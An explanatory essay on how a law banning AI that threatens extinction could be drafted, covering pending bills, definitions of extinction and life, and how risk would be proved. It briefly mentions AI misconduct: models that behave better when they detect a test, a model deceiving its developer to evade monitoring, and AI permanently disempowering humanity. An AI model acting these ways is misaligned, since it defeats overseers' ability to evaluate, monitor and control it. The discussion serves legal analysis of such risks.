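# Drafting a legal ban on AI that threatens the extinction of organic life

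## What such a ban is and where the wording has appeared

A ban on AI that threatens extinction is a law against building a certain kind of artificial intelligence, on the ground that the finished system could kill everyone, or everything alive. No country has enacted one. In October 2025 more than 2,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement urging a ban on developing "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The Daily Beast, in *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, quoted the statement's warning of "potential human extinction". Bills followed in London and Washington in September 2026. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described Sanders, a senator from Vermont, as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright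 ban.

A legislator who shares the worry still has to write the thing down. The plainest attempt might read:

> No person shall develop artificial intelligence that threatens the extinction of organic life.

Call this the test clause. It sounds like a statute and its purpose is obvious, but a judge could do very little with it.

### The parts of the clause

To convict someone under a criminal ban, a prosecutor needs its text to cover about eight things. The test clause has wording for five of them.

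| Part | Words in the test clause | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | "No person" | Whether companies, universities and the state itself count |
| Forbidden conduct | "develop" | Whether running, selling or copying a finished system counts |
| Banned object | "artificial intelligence" | Everything from a spam filter upwards could qualify |
| Harm | "the extinction of organic life" | Which organisms, and whether a few survivors defeat the charge |
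| Link between object and harm | "threatens" | How likely the harm must be, and on whose evidence |
| Mental element (state of mind) | None | Intention, knowledge, recklessness, negligence, or nothing at all |
| Sanction | None | Prison, a fine, destruction of the system |
| Enforcer | None | Who investigates, who can order work to stop, who prosecutes |

Two of the empty rows are the easiest defects to fix, because a drafter can add a penalty and an agency in a few lines. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, includes both: up to 20 years in prison for individuals, a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and a new federal agency to oversee the most advanced systems. The phrase "No person" is also easy to fix by defining "person" broadly. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025),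 usually cited as A 3356, defines the term to include partnerships, corporations, associations and "any other entity".

The missing mental element needs more thought, because who goes to prison depends on it. Suppose a company trains a model that its engineers believe is safe, and outside experts later show that it was extremely dangerous. If the offence requires intention or knowledge, the engineers are innocent. If recklessness is enough (going ahead despite a serious risk that one knew of or, under some statutes, should have considered), the case depends on what warnings they had. If negligence is enough, it depends on what a competent engineer would have noticed. If the offence requires no mental element, they are guilty however careful they were. The test clause is equally consistent with all four standards.

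The parts of the ban that do have wording are the harder problem, because each word seems clear but is difficult to apply. Someone who downloads a finished model and runs it has arguably not "developed" anything. The verb "threatens" is also loose. A chatbot that writes a promise to end all life threatens extinction in one ordinary sense of the word, though nobody would want to prosecute its maker for that.

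### Harm done and harm risked

Criminal law can punish people for causing harm or for creating a risk of it. A result offence, such as murder, is complete only when the stated harm has occurred. An endangerment offence, such as drunk driving, is complete when someone creates the stated risk, whether or not harm follows.

A legislature can use either form, or both, for most harms, but not for extinction. If the offence required the end of organic life, no prosecutor, court or defendant would remain once it had been committed. The clause would be vacuous, because no conduct could ever be shown to breach it. The law of attempts would not solve this problem, because an attempt generally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm, and supporters of a ban worry mostly about developers who mean no harm and turn out to be wrong.

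So the test clause has to be an endangerment offence, and its effect depends entirely on what "threatens" means. If the word means near-certainty, no prosecutor could prove the case in advance, and the clause is vacuous again. If it means any chance at all, the clause is overbroad, meaning that it also catches conduct its drafters did not mean to forbid. It would cover a great deal of routine machine-learning research, because few scientists would swear that the chance is exactly zero. Much of the drafter's work is finding a meaning between the two.

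California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, dealt with AI that might cause mass casualties or very large property damage. Technology companies objected to it, and LexisNexis (2024) reported that the amended version limited their liability to cases where their systems "actually cause harm or imminent danger to the public". This wording covers both actual harm and the danger of it. Both can work for mass casualties, because courts would still exist after a disaster that killed thousands. No court would exist after extinction, so only "imminent danger" is useful there. Even that wording fits poorly, because the danger from a model still in training may be years off, and by the time it is imminent, an order to stop may come too late.

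### Ban or licence

A criminal ban forbids the conduct to everyone, and a court decides afterwards whether someone broke it. A licensing law forbids the conduct to anyone without permission, and an agency decides beforehand whether to grant it. Adding "without a licence" to the test clause can be enough to turn a ban into a licensing law, but it moves the burden of proof. Under a ban, the state must prove the danger to the criminal standard. Under a licensing law, the developer must satisfy the agency, so thin or disputed evidence about a new system counts against the developer.

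That is an advantage when the danger is hard to prove. But a licensing scheme presupposes that some version of the activity is acceptable, which supporters of a total ban deny. It also needs officials who can judge the applications.

New York's A 3356 combines licensing with a ban. It would require "high-risk" systems to have a licence, which the state could refuse, suspend or revoke. Licensees would have to keep operating logs for ten years and be able to shut their systems down. The bill would also ban a short list of systems outright. The US bill, according to MeriTalk, would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. For systems below the banned level, the US bill looks more like the first stage of a licensing scheme than a criminal ban.

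### Tracing the phrase

A 2023 Rhode Island bill, H 5866, is an obvious place to look for the wording "the extinction of organic life", since it dealt with both environmental catastrophe and artificial intelligence. Bloomberg Law reported in *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) that the bill aimed to protect citizens from "inhaled" internet hubs that would give AI control over their bodies. The article grouped the bill with a North Dakota law that denies legal personhood to AI and an Arizona bill to keep AI out of elections, which the governor vetoed.

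*The Atmosphere Protection Act* (2023), as introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly, would have banned cloud-seeding, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) and other deliberate pollution of the air. The sensors appear in one of its legislative findings, the passages that set out a bill's reasons. That finding warns of a network of worn, swallowed, inhaled or injected chips, and of "loss of autonomy under an overarching Artificial Intelligence". The bill also defines AI, as systems that "mimic human intelligence to perform tasks and can iteratively improve themselves". The definition ensures that the ban covers polluting activities whether a human or a machine carries them out, but the bill would not have prohibited building AI.

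The bill contains neither "extinction" nor "organic life". The word "organic" appears in a remark that "organic materials such as living tissues" absorb ultraviolet light. The closest reference to extinction is a finding that attributes "the reduction and ultimate eradication of animal and insect populations" to microwave radiation from wireless equipment.

Later versions come closer. *The Rhode Island Clean Air Preservation Act* (2024), also before the Rhode Island General Assembly, contains a finding that weather-engineering aerosols combined with electromagnetic radiation cause "the desiccation of all biological life". This is plainly false, and *The Rhode Island Clean Air Preservation Act* (2025), before the same body, weakens the claim to "the potential to cause harm and desiccation of all biological life". The 2025 bill also mentions AI but does not connect it to this danger.

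The 2025 version's list of "entities" that can commit the offence includes individuals, companies, universities, armed forces and "artificial intelligence (AI)". The bill defines AI as "a field of science and technology". That definition may work in other clauses, but read literally here, it means a field of science could commit a felony and face at least five years in prison.

The New Hampshire General Court's *The Clean Atmosphere Preservation Act* (2024) and the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4687* (2024) repeat much of the Rhode Island material, but neither mentions AI or extinction. Both have the same numerical limits on radio signals and ionizing radiation and the same $500,000 figure for a fine. Among the AI bills, only the New York bill refers to other living things. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that cause "material harm to persons, wildlife, or the environment". Such harm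 can fall far short of extinction, and the bill requires a licence for these systems rather than banning them. Searches have turned up no bill that uses the phrase "extinction of organic life", so the test clause is a constructed example.

### What the atmosphere bills get right and wrong

H 5866 is still worth a drafter's attention because it has most of what the test clause lacks. It binds a long list of bodies, including the federal government, and covers only deliberate pollution. The offence is a felony, punishable by a fine of at least $500,000, at least three years in prison, or both, and each day of violation counts separately. The bill puts the director of the state's environmental agency in charge, who can issue a cease-and-desist order with the force of a court order.

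The eradication of animal life and the desiccation of all life appear in these bills' findings, the section that gives the reasons for the law, so prosecutors don't have to prove them. The test clause, however, makes the threat of extinction part of the offence, so the state would have to prove it in every case. A drafter could move the word "extinction" into the findings and ban something easier to prove.

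Choosing a condition that is easier to prove is not enough by itself, because the condition can still be too broad, as in H 5866. Under that bill, a magnetic field above one milligauss is one of the readings that trigger an order to shut down the antennas on the measured structure, except those that emergency services and aviation need. The Earth's own field is several hundred milligauss, so read literally, the condition holds at every address in Rhode Island. The limit for radio signals, minus 85 decibel-milliwatts, is a tenth of the power that the 2025 sponsors equated with five bars on a mobile phone. These limits are proxy thresholds, measurable quantities that stand in for a danger nobody can measure directly, and the sponsors set them so low that the clause is overbroad despite its precise numbers.

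A bill can also name an enforcer that lacks the expertise for the job. In the fiscal note to New Hampshire's bill, the Department of Environmental Services said it had no expertise in or knowledge of the subject. It expected social media to prompt a steady stream of complaints and thought it might need ten or more new staff. An agency told to police AI that threatens all life would face the same difficulty with a much harder subject.

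### Bills, laws and where the texts stand

None of the atmosphere bills became law. A bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it and, in the American system, the governor or president signs it or the legislature overrides a veto. Most of the texts here stopped in committee. Rhode Island committees usually stop a bill by recommending that it be held "for further study", which leaves it without a vote.

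The British superintelligence bill is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member of Parliament who is not a minister. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, and Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that it was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of "extinction risk" from such systems. Private member's bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. The US Congress has no equivalent category, since members introduce every bill there. The Sanders bill is therefore an ordinary bill and, like most bills in Congress, is unlikely to pass.

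California and New York have each enacted a narrower AI safety law that regulates developers of the most advanced models but does not ban superintelligence. *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (News From The States, 2025) described the laws' target as harm on the scale of dozens of casualties or billion-dollar damages.

The main texts, with their status as of early October 2026:

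- March 2023, Rhode Island H 5866: a committee held it for further study eight days after its introduction, and Open States' *HB 5866* shows no votes.
- October 2023, New York A 8195, the forerunner of A 3356: dead, according to LegiScan's *NY A08195*.
- January 2024, Rhode Island H 7295: held for further study on 6 February 2024, according to Open States' *HB 7295*.
- 2024, New Hampshire HB 1700: the House killed it by 315 votes to 58 on 8 February 2024. It returned in 2025 as HB 764 and drew a negative committee report, "DNP" (do not pass) in LegiPlex's *New Hampshire House Bill HB764*.
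- 2024, Minnesota HF 4687: introduced in the House. A Senate bill on the same subject is dead, according to LegiScan's *MN SF4630*.
- 2024, California SB 1047: passed by the legislature; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- January 2025, New York A 3356: still in committee in LegiList's *A 3356*, where the latest action is of 7 January 2026.
- January 2025, Rhode Island H 5217: held for further study on 6 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *The Rhode Island Clean Air Preservation Act*.
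- 2025, California's frontier-AI law, SB 53: law. Newsom signed it in September 2025.
- 2025, New York's RAISE Act: law. The National Law Review reported Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- January 2026, Rhode Island H 7422, the latest atmosphere bill: dead since 11 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *The Rhode Island Clean Air Preservation Act*.
- September 2026, UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill: introduced, not law.
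- September 2026, US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar: introduced, not law.

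## Defining extinction and organic life

The test clause forbids AI that threatens "the extinction of organic life". This phrase can mean the end of all organic life or the end of any form of it, including a single species. Ordinary English permits both readings. People who complain that a factory threatens "marine life", for example, rarely mean all marine life.

A drafter first has to settle whether "extinction of organic life" means the loss of every kind of organism in the definition or of any one of them. Adding organisms to the definition narrows the ban if all of them must die out, but widens it if the loss of one is enough. So a legislator who changes "human extinction" to "extinction of organic life", hoping to make the ban stronger, may end up with one that almost nothing breaches.

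### If the phrase means all organic life

Killing all life on a planet is very hard. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) worked out what it would take to sterilise a planet like the Earth. Their test case was the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that can survive a few minutes at 150 °C, decades at −20 °C, and roughly a thousand times the radiation that would kill a person. Most disasters would leave some life. Losing the ozone layer would be terrible for life on land, but seawater would shield many marine species. The dark winter after an asteroid impact would starve whatever depends on sunlight, but life around volcanic vents on the deep sea floor would survive. They concluded that sterilising the planet would take enough heat to boil the oceans.

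The oceans hold about 1.35 × 10²¹ kg of water, and each kilogram takes 4,184 joules to warm by one degree, so warming all of it by 100 degrees takes about 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules. That is nearly a million years of humanity's current energy use, which is roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg to deliver that much heat, and Sloan and colleagues counted only 19 known asteroids of that size, plus a few dwarf planets. A supernova would have to explode at about a thirtieth of the distance to the nearest star to deliver as much heat. By comparison, the impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs killed about 75% of species and left deep-sea creatures largely unaffected.

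The threshold could be too low, because it is a minimum that assumes heat spreads evenly through the water, and because some microbes are hardier than tardigrades and grow in water above 100 °C. It could also be too high, since Sloan and colleagues allow that a runaway greenhouse effect might cut the energy needed by a factor of about 100. Indirect effects matter in smaller disasters too. According to *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026), the deadliest part of a fairly close gamma-ray burst (a jet of radiation from a dying or colliding star) is the chain of atmospheric and ecological damage that follows.

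A more serious limitation for a drafter is that all these causes are astronomical. An asteroid impact is a single event that does not target survivors. An AI that kept building factories and power stations for centuries might, in principle, heat the planet until nothing could live on it, and the asteroid figures do not rule that out. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the danger extended to every organism, even bacteria in cracks in rock, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would be enough.

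Human extinction would barely change the amount of life on Earth. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 gigatonnes of carbon, of which humans account for 0.06 gigatonnes. The table applies the paper's figures to four hypothetical disasters.

| What dies | Carbon lost (gigatonnes) | Share of living mass left |
|---|---|---|
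| Every human being | 0.06 | 99.99% |
| Every animal, humans included | about 2 | 99.6% |
| Humans, livestock and all crops | about 10 | 98% |
| Everything except life deep underground | about 470 | 15% |

The estimated total could be off by a factor of 1.7 and the figure for bacteria by a factor of ten, but neither error would change the first row much. Counting tree trunks as non-living would not change it much either. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living wood, and on that basis the human share rises from 0.01% to 0.04%. Bar-On and colleagues also report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since before civilisation. If the forests grew back, there could be more organic life a few centuries after human extinction than there is today.

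Suppose a company builds a system that is certain to kill every human being. Under the all-life reading, its lawyers could admit this and still argue that the ban does not apply, because bacteria below the sea floor would survive. The clause would therefore have no practical effect. A judge might reject such a literal reading and hold that the legislature must have meant humanity. But American courts also apply the rule of lenity, which resolves genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, who here would want the reading that requires all life to die.

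### If it means any form of organic life

The other reading has the opposite problem, as malaria research shows. A gene drive is a genetic modification that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half or so, so it can spread through a wild population even when it harms the animals that carry it. One type stops either males or females from developing, which makes the population crash. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, discuss using such a drive against *Anopheles gambiae*, a group of African mosquito species that carry malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year.

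Suppose a laboratory trains an AI model to design a drive that will wipe out one of these species. The mosquito is a form of organic life, and the model threatens its extinction. Under the any-form reading, the laboratory has committed the same offence as someone who builds a machine to kill everybody. The laboratory might commit this offence without intending extinction. Most commentators want only to suppress the mosquitoes for a time or in one region, but Kaebnick and colleagues see a "very slight risk" that such a drive would destroy a species. The test clause does not settle whether a very slight risk counts as a threat.

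The mosquito is not the only candidate for deliberate extinction. Another leading one is the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and occasionally people. Several countries have already eliminated it locally by releasing huge numbers of sterilised flies, and most of the paper's 19 authors found the case for eradicating it everywhere compelling. They also point out that eliminating *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria, would be a deliberate extinction that is easier to justify. An AI that designed a good enough set of malaria treatments could therefore break the ban.

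The any-form reading has some merit. Kaebnick and colleagues think deliberate extinction is acceptable only very rarely, and they oppose using gene drives against rats and mice on islands if there is more than a negligible risk of losing the whole species. A legislature might reasonably want to control AI models that design gene drives, but a rule about gene drives themselves would work better, because a drive designed by a human geneticist is just as dangerous. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, by four of the same group, sets out conditions for going ahead: very strong moral arguments, decisions made together with local communities, and careful study of the environmental effects. A permit process is much better suited to weighing these than a jury deciding whether someone committed a crime.

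An exemption for pests would only partly fix the clause. The U.S. *Endangered Species Act* of 1973 withholds protection from any insect that the government finds to be a pest whose protection would pose an "overwhelming and overriding" risk to people. Copying that exemption would allow the mosquito and screwworm projects, but not work against *Plasmodium*, which is a single-celled parasite rather than an insect. The act needs no exemption for germs because it protects only animals and plants. A ban that protects all "organic life" would need exemptions for parasites, bacteria and perhaps viruses, and the drafter would have to keep adding to them.

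### The edges of "organic"

Legislatures have little practice at defining life. For example, the Rhode Island General Assembly's 2024 atmosphere bill warns of the desiccation of "all biological life" and defines 28 terms, including "laser" and "website", but does not define "life".

The word "organic" helps the test clause in only one way, by stopping a defendant from arguing that life would continue in the form of computers. Otherwise it causes problems, and how serious they are depends on which reading the court has chosen.

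Many biologists would not call viruses alive, because a virus can't copy itself outside a host cell, but Bar-On and colleagues included them in their census, at about three times the mass of humanity. Whether viruses count as life hardly matters under the all-life reading, since they could not reproduce once every host was dead. Under the any-form reading, if viruses count as life, the ban would make an AI that helps to eradicate polio illegal.

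Synthetic cells cause problems under both readings. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre, announced a bacterium controlled by a genome that its scientists had built from chemicals. The cell was made of the same materials as other bacteria and it reproduced, so it is hard to argue that it was not organic life. Under the any-form reading, destroying the only stock of such a strain would be an extinction. The all-life reading has a worse problem, because if an AI designed a microbe that killed and replaced everything else on Earth, the charge would fail as long as the microbe survived, since it would be organic life too. A drafter could deal with this by protecting only organisms that existed before the act came into force.

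If "organic life" means all living things, natural microbes make its extinction nearly impossible, as the biomass figures show. Limiting the phrase to animals excludes bacteria but still includes tardigrades, which are also very hard to wipe out.

Fertility clinics keep large numbers of human embryos frozen in liquid nitrogen. If every person died, some of the embryos would survive until the nitrogen boiled away, and it would be unclear whether humanity was extinct in the meantime. Kaebnick and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem for flies by defining full extinction as "global eradication outside of ex situ holding facilities", such as laboratories and zoos. In a law about humans, one sentence excluding embryos and cell samples would be enough.

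### Definitions that law and science already use

A court will be more comfortable with existing definitions than with new ones, although none of them was written for such a ban. The closest American text is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which ordered the federal government to assess the worst dangers facing civilisation. Its definitions are in section 821 of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title.

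Other useful wording comes from conservation and international law. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, has a test for declaring a species extinct. Sources in international law include the 1948 Genocide Convention and the 1976 ENMOD treaty, which forbids states to use environmental modification, such as deliberate changes to the weather, as a weapon. In June 2021, a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, proposed a definition of ecocide as an international crime.

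| Text | Key words | What it protects | Must the loss be total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | Humanity | Yes |
| Endangered Species Act | "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range" | One species | No |
| IUCN test | "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died" | One species or subspecies | Yes |
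| Genocide Convention | Intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part" | A national, ethnical, racial or religious group | No |
| ENMOD | "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" | Other states in the treaty | No |
| Ecocide panel | "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment" | The environment | No |

The American definition of "existential risk" covers the right harm, but Congress did not need to make it precise, because the act requires an assessment and a report every ten years and imposes no prison sentences. The definition uses the word "potential" without setting a minimum probability, and the act never defines "human extinction". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the resulting assessment for the research institute RAND, and they needed a section headed "Differing Interpretations of Human Extinction".

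Section 821 also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" separately, and that term covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". A U.S. Senate bill with the same list of examples had instead referred to the destruction of civilisation or to threats that could "lead to human extinction", but the enacted definition omits those words. A ban that borrowed "existential threat" from the U.S. Code instead of "existential risk" would therefore cover AI that could bring down a power grid.

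A ban on dangerous AI should not rely on an undefined term like "significant" to cover partial loss, as the Endangered Species Act does. Congress wanted to protect a species before it was in trouble everywhere, so it added "a significant portion of its range" but did not say how much was significant. In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *The Meaning of "In Danger of Extinction"* (2007), the department's chief lawyer acknowledged that people were still asking what the phrase meant 33 years later. *Significant Portion of Its Range* (2020) describes the department as still struggling to produce a workable definition, even though it had many biologists and was dealing with animals they could count.

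The IUCN test is much clearer, because "the last individual" needs no interpretation. The IUCN also has a separate category, Extinct in the Wild, for species that survive only in captivity, in cultivation or in populations far outside their old range. But the test is for declaring an extinction that has already happened, after exhaustive surveys have failed to find a living individual. A drafter can use it to define the forbidden outcome, but a court can't use it to decide whether a new AI system is likely to cause that outcome.

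The genocide definition's phrase "in whole or in part" would let the ban cover a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. International courts have read "part" to mean a substantial part, so the phrase does not cover every killing. The rest of the definition fits badly because it requires an intent to destroy a particular national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such". The developers whom supporters of a ban worry about do not intend to destroy anyone, and humanity as a whole is not such a group.

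ENMOD and the ecocide definition use similar words for very different amounts of damage. ENMOD covers effects that are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Its negotiators recorded an understanding that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. The ecocide panel required damage to be severe and also either widespread or long-term, and it defined "long-term" as damage that is irreversible or that nature could not repair within a reasonable period. The irreversibility test is worth borrowing for an AI ban, but the adjectives are much less useful unless the act defines each one.

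### What "human extinction" leaves out

Replacing "extinction of organic life" with "human extinction" would fix most of the problems described so far, but it would also leave large gaps. The mosquito project would be legal, and a defendant could no longer argue that bacteria would survive.

A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's more than eight billion people would leave over 800,000 alive, so humanity would not be extinct. A defendant could argue that extinction was unlikely because people on isolated islands or in submarines or bunkers might survive even if nearly everyone else died. Other AI laws avoid this problem by setting a number of deaths, which also makes the harm easier to prove.

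The other gap is an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of the world. An AI might leave most people alive but make every important decision, with no way for anyone to remove it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* refers to the "disempowerment of humanity", which would cover this. Philosophers who study existential risk usually include such outcomes, so they use the term more broadly than the U.S. Code does. The IUCN's Extinct in the Wild category is a fair comparison, because conservationists don't consider it a success when a zoo keeps an animal alive indefinitely.

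Including loss of human control makes the definition harder to apply. Death is easy to recognise, but people disagree about who is in control even now. A company that depends on software its staff don't understand has lost some control, and so has a government that can't switch off its payments system. The drafter can exclude most of these cases by requiring that the loss be permanent and affect humanity as a whole. A court would still have to predict whether a loss is permanent, relying on experts who disagree.

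### What is gained by protecting other life

There are decent moral and practical reasons to keep non-human life in the law. Many people think that destroying the world's animals and forests would be a terrible wrong even if humans survived, for instance in sealed cities with artificial food, and a ban limited to human extinction would not cover that. On the practical side, an AI-designed organism that destroyed ocean plankton or pollinating insects could cause famine later, and a prosecutor might find the ecological damage easier to prove than the chain of events leading from it to human extinction.

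As already described, the main losses are a ban on useful medicine if the threshold is low and an impossible burden of proof if it is high. A legislature may also not want to settle a disagreement about values in a criminal statute. Kaebnick and colleagues treat a species as having high value that other interests can outweigh, and note that claims about a species' value in itself are highly contested. If the test depended on how much a particular species matters, a jury would have to resolve that disagreement.

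A drafter can avoid most of this by making the loss of other life a separate harm with its own high threshold. The extinction that killed the dinosaurs eliminated 75% of species, so a threshold of more than half of known species would cover a comparable disaster without restricting the malaria researchers.

### Three workable definitions

The narrowest version protects only the human species:

> "Human extinction" means a condition in which no living human being remains. A frozen embryo, a cell sample or a genetic record is not a living human being.

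This definition is the clearest of the three and the safest basis for a long prison sentence. Its weakness is that it would not cover an event that left a few thousand survivors. The more obvious wording, "the death of every living person", does not work because everyone now alive will die anyway.

A second version deals with survivors:

> "Destruction of humanity" means human extinction, the death of more than a stated share of the human population, or a condition in which humanity as a whole can never regain control of its own affairs.

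This is closer to what most supporters of a ban fear. The legislature has to set the share. The last part is the most open to argument, so a cautious drafter could leave it out of the criminal offence and use it only as a ground for refusing a licence, where the developer has to satisfy an agency.

The third version can stand beside either of the others, for a legislature that also wants to protect the rest of nature:

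> "Destruction of the biosphere" means the extinction in the wild, within fifty years, of most of the animal and plant species known to science when this act takes effect.

The word "most" makes a separate exemption for pest control unnecessary, since wiping out the screwworm and every malaria mosquito would fall far short of it. The fixed date excludes organisms invented later. This definition should follow the definition of human extinction, joined by "or", because "and" would require a prosecutor to prove both disasters. It would still be hard to apply. Scientists have described about a million insect species, so insects would dominate the total, and for many of them nobody knows how large the population is or whether it is already disappearing.

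## Defining "threatens": how likely the harm must be and how it is shown

After defining the harm, an act must connect it to a particular AI system. The test clause relies on one verb to do this, "threatens", which has at least four meanings in ordinary English. A blackmailer threatens people by saying he intends to hurt them. An army threatens a city that it is strong enough to take. Dry weather threatens a harvest by making a bad one more likely. A fire that threatens a village is usually already burning.

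A judge could read the clause as covering AI that intends extinction, AI that is capable of causing it, AI that makes it more likely, or AI that has begun to cause it.

### Four meanings and the evidence each needs

Suppose a company trains a model that is extremely good at designing viruses. The model has never shown any sign of intending to hurt people, and the company keeps it on guarded servers. If "threatens" refers to intention or to harm already under way, the company has not broken the ban. If it refers to capability, the company probably has. If it means making the harm more likely, the answer depends mostly on how well the servers are guarded.

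To prove intention, a prosecutor would need evidence of the system's goals, which might come from its behaviour over many trials, its written reasoning, or measurements of its internal workings. All of these are hard to interpret. Researchers have found, for example, that some models behave better when they detect a test. Even with perfect evidence of goals, a ban that required intention would miss most of what its supporters fear, which is a system that kills people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

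Capability is easier to test, and California legislators once considered building a law around it. According to LegiPlex's summary, an early draft of SB 1047 would have made developers determine before training whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. A single test can reveal a dangerous ability, but ruling one out takes a great many. If a model passes *n* independent tests with no failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure, under the same conditions that the model will meet in use. Capability alone is also a poor measure of danger, because it leaves out the safeguards, the off switch and the people in charge.

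The probability reading takes all of these into account, but it needs a baseline and a minimum. A later text of the California bill, reproduced as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". That definition works for a duty to report incidents, but it would be far too broad in a criminal ban, because even a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion is an increase. The baseline is also a problem, because a model that speeds up vaccine research might lower the risk from natural epidemics and raise the risk from engineered ones, and a court would have to decide whether to offset one against the other.

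If "threatens" means that the harm has begun, the evidence is of a kind courts routinely handle, such as server logs, payment records and seized equipment. California's SB 53 lists such events, which it calls critical safety incidents. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

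But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities advanced rapidly.

Added probability is therefore the best of the four meanings for a ban on development. It covers accidents, which the intention reading does not cover, and it lets a court act before the damage starts. Capability tests and early incidents can still be evidence of the risk. But a judge cannot learn any of this from the word "threatens", so the drafter should replace it with "creates a risk" and say how large the risk must be.

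### One developer's share of a common danger

A result offence, which requires the harm to have occurred, would avoid the argument about probability, but it would be useless against extinction because no one would be left to enforce it. If the offence required a smaller harm, such as the first thousand deaths, the state could prosecute people who had already caused a disaster, but not a developer whose system was about to cause a larger one.

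An endangerment offence raises a different problem, because many people's work contributes to extinction risk from AI. Suppose five companies train similar models within a few months. Each can argue that stopping would have made no difference because the other four would have continued. If the court asks whether the danger would have existed without the defendant's conduct, all five arguments succeed and nobody is held responsible.

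Civil courts have sometimes held defendants liable without proof of which one caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. In California, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) let victims of a harmful drug recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Criminal courts are much less willing to convict without such proof, and they could not sensibly base prison sentences on market share.

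Ordinary endangerment offences suggest a better answer. A drunk driver can't escape conviction by pointing to other drunk drivers on the same road, because the offence concerns the danger of his own driving. A drafter can apply this to AI in one sentence: "It is no defence that another person would have created the same risk."

That sentence covers rivals but not people who build on a developer's work. If a company releases a model and a terrorist uses it to make a weapon, the company's share of the blame depends on the causal test. New York's legislators wrote three different tests within about a year. An early print of the state's RAISE Act, numbered 6953-A on the New York State Senate's website, would have held a developer responsible if its activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the other person to inflict the harm.

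The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. According to AGORA's copy of that text, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The other person's conduct also had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and the developer must have been able to prevent or mitigate it by reasonable means. The amended act dropped the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The test is now only whether a model will "materially contribute" to the harm.

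The June 2025 wording would be close to useless in an extinction ban, because almost nobody thinks that the end of humanity is the *probable* consequence of releasing any one model. "Materially contribute" would be far easier for a prosecutor to prove, though a judge would have to decide how much contribution is material.

### Two cut-offs and five estimates

A legislature could try to avoid such adjectives by writing a number into the act, such as a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 chance amounts to 82 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), roughly the population of Germany. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance amounts to 8,200. Even the lower cut-off therefore represents more expected deaths than almost any industrial accident has caused, so it is not obviously unreasonable.

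The difficulty is finding out which side of the line a system falls on. The best-known estimates come from two research organisations. One of them, AI Impacts, surveys researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. In late 2023 it questioned 2,778 of them, and the median answer to one version of its question was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years.

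In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In 2023 the institute also had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks discussing the question. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

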